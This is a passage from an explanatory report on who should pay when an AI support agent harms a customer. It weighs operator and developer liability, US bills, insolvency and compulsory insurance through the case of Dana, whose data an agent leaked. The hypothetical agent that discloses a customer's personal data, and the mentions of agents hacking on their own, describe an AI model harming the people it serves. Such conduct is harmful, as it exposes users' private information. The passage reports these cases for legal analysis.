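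The case for sharing liability with developers is that they can often prevent a fault more cheaply than the businesses using their models. Suppose 1,000 shops use agents based on Orrery's model. If each shop spends $500 a year on identity checks, the total is $500,000 a year. If Orrery can correct the model's behaviour once for $100,000, leaving the problem to the shops would be wasteful. But Orrery will have little reason to spend the money if only the shops pay for leaks.

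Some checks belong in the software whatever the model does, so Tallis may be better placed than either of them. The European think tank interface calls the difficulty of dividing responsibility among so many contributors a "many hands" problem. It points to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in a self-driving car to manufacturers or software developers once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. The comparison is weaker for support agents because an operator like Fenwick still sets their instructions and permissions.

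American politicians are divided over the same question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to ensure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", and the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. But *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it is uncertain whether a model's developer or the business using it would be liable. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and nobody would be liable.

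Several bills would settle parts of the dispute in different ways:

| Proposal | Who would be liable, and when | Would it help Dana over the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage; developers who fail to take reasonable precautions and knew or should have known that their agent could hack | Probably not, because the agent answered a question and did not hack anything |
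| CLAIM Act (Trahan, draft) | Developers, even if they took reasonable care | Possibly, against Orrery or Tallis, depending on which harms it covers |
| S. 2081 | Certain developers would be immune from civil claims | No, and it could block a claim against Orrery |

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Hawley and Murphy bill would create both civil and criminal liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the separate tests for operators and developers. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties like Dana to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The findings of S. 2081, in Congress Docket's *A bill to establish immunity from civil liability*, emphasise professional services such as healthcare and law, where a trained person can check the AI's work,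 a protection Dana did not have.

A sensible rule would let the injured person claim from the operator first, because she usually knows who the operator is and the operator chose to put the agent in front of her. The operator could then recover a share from the software author or model developer if their faults contributed. The injured person should also be able to sue the author or developer directly, especially over a fault that affects many operators or that a developer knew about and concealed. Developers would object that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. That is a good reason to excuse Orrery for the returns policy, but not for a weakness it had found in its own tests.

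### When the operator has no money

Suppose a court awards Dana $2,500 for her expenses after the leak and $5,000 for distress. It assigns 60% of the fault to Fenwick, 30% to Tallis and 10% to Orrery. Fenwick then goes bankrupt and pays nothing.

Under California's usual rules, Dana could collect the whole $2,500 for her expenses from either Tallis or Orrery, but each would owe only its own share of the damages for distress, which is $1,500 for Tallis and $500 for Orrery. She would therefore get $4,500 of the $7,500. If the court found only Fenwick liable, she would get nothing, so whether developers share liability matters most when the operator cannot pay.

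An operator with little money also has less reason to be careful, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. The identity check in the earlier example cost $500 a year and prevented an expected $2,000 of harm. If Fenwick has only $30,000, that is the most it can lose from a leak. The check lowers the chance of a leak by one percentage point, so it saves Fenwick at most $300 a year, and skipping it would be cheaper.

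Limiting liability to an agent's own funds would make this worse. *Operational Agency* describes how Roman masters could let their slaves trade with a separate fund. A master who had ordered a deal was fully liable for it, but otherwise creditors could claim only up to the value of the fund. Similarly, if an A-corp had $1,000 in its account, Dana could claim only up to that amount from it. If its owners could reasonably have prevented the harm, Arbel and colleagues would let her claim against them too.

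Compulsory insurance could deal with both problems. Dana would have someone to pay her, and an insurer that priced the risk accurately would charge Fenwick about $2,000 a year less for using the identity check. The UK's rules for self-driving cars are a suitable model. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under a similar rule, Dana would not have to wait while Fenwick, Tallis and Orrery argued about their shares.

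*Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Insurers have little data on harm by agents, and many claims could arrive at once. If 1,000 shops each have an independent 1% chance of a $50,000 claim, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $500,000. If the shops all share one flaw in Orrery's model, there may be no claims for years and then 1,000 in a week, costing $50 million. Insurers would probably cap their payments or require Orrery to cover some of the loss.

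Insurance also tends to exclude deliberate harm, so it may not help the victim of an operator who ordered an agent to harass her. Requiring insurance makes most sense for the operators who should register first, those whose agents handle significant sums or do high-risk work. The requirement might not apply to Fenwick, so a shop that uses a support agent should check whether its ordinary business policy covers what the agent says and discloses.
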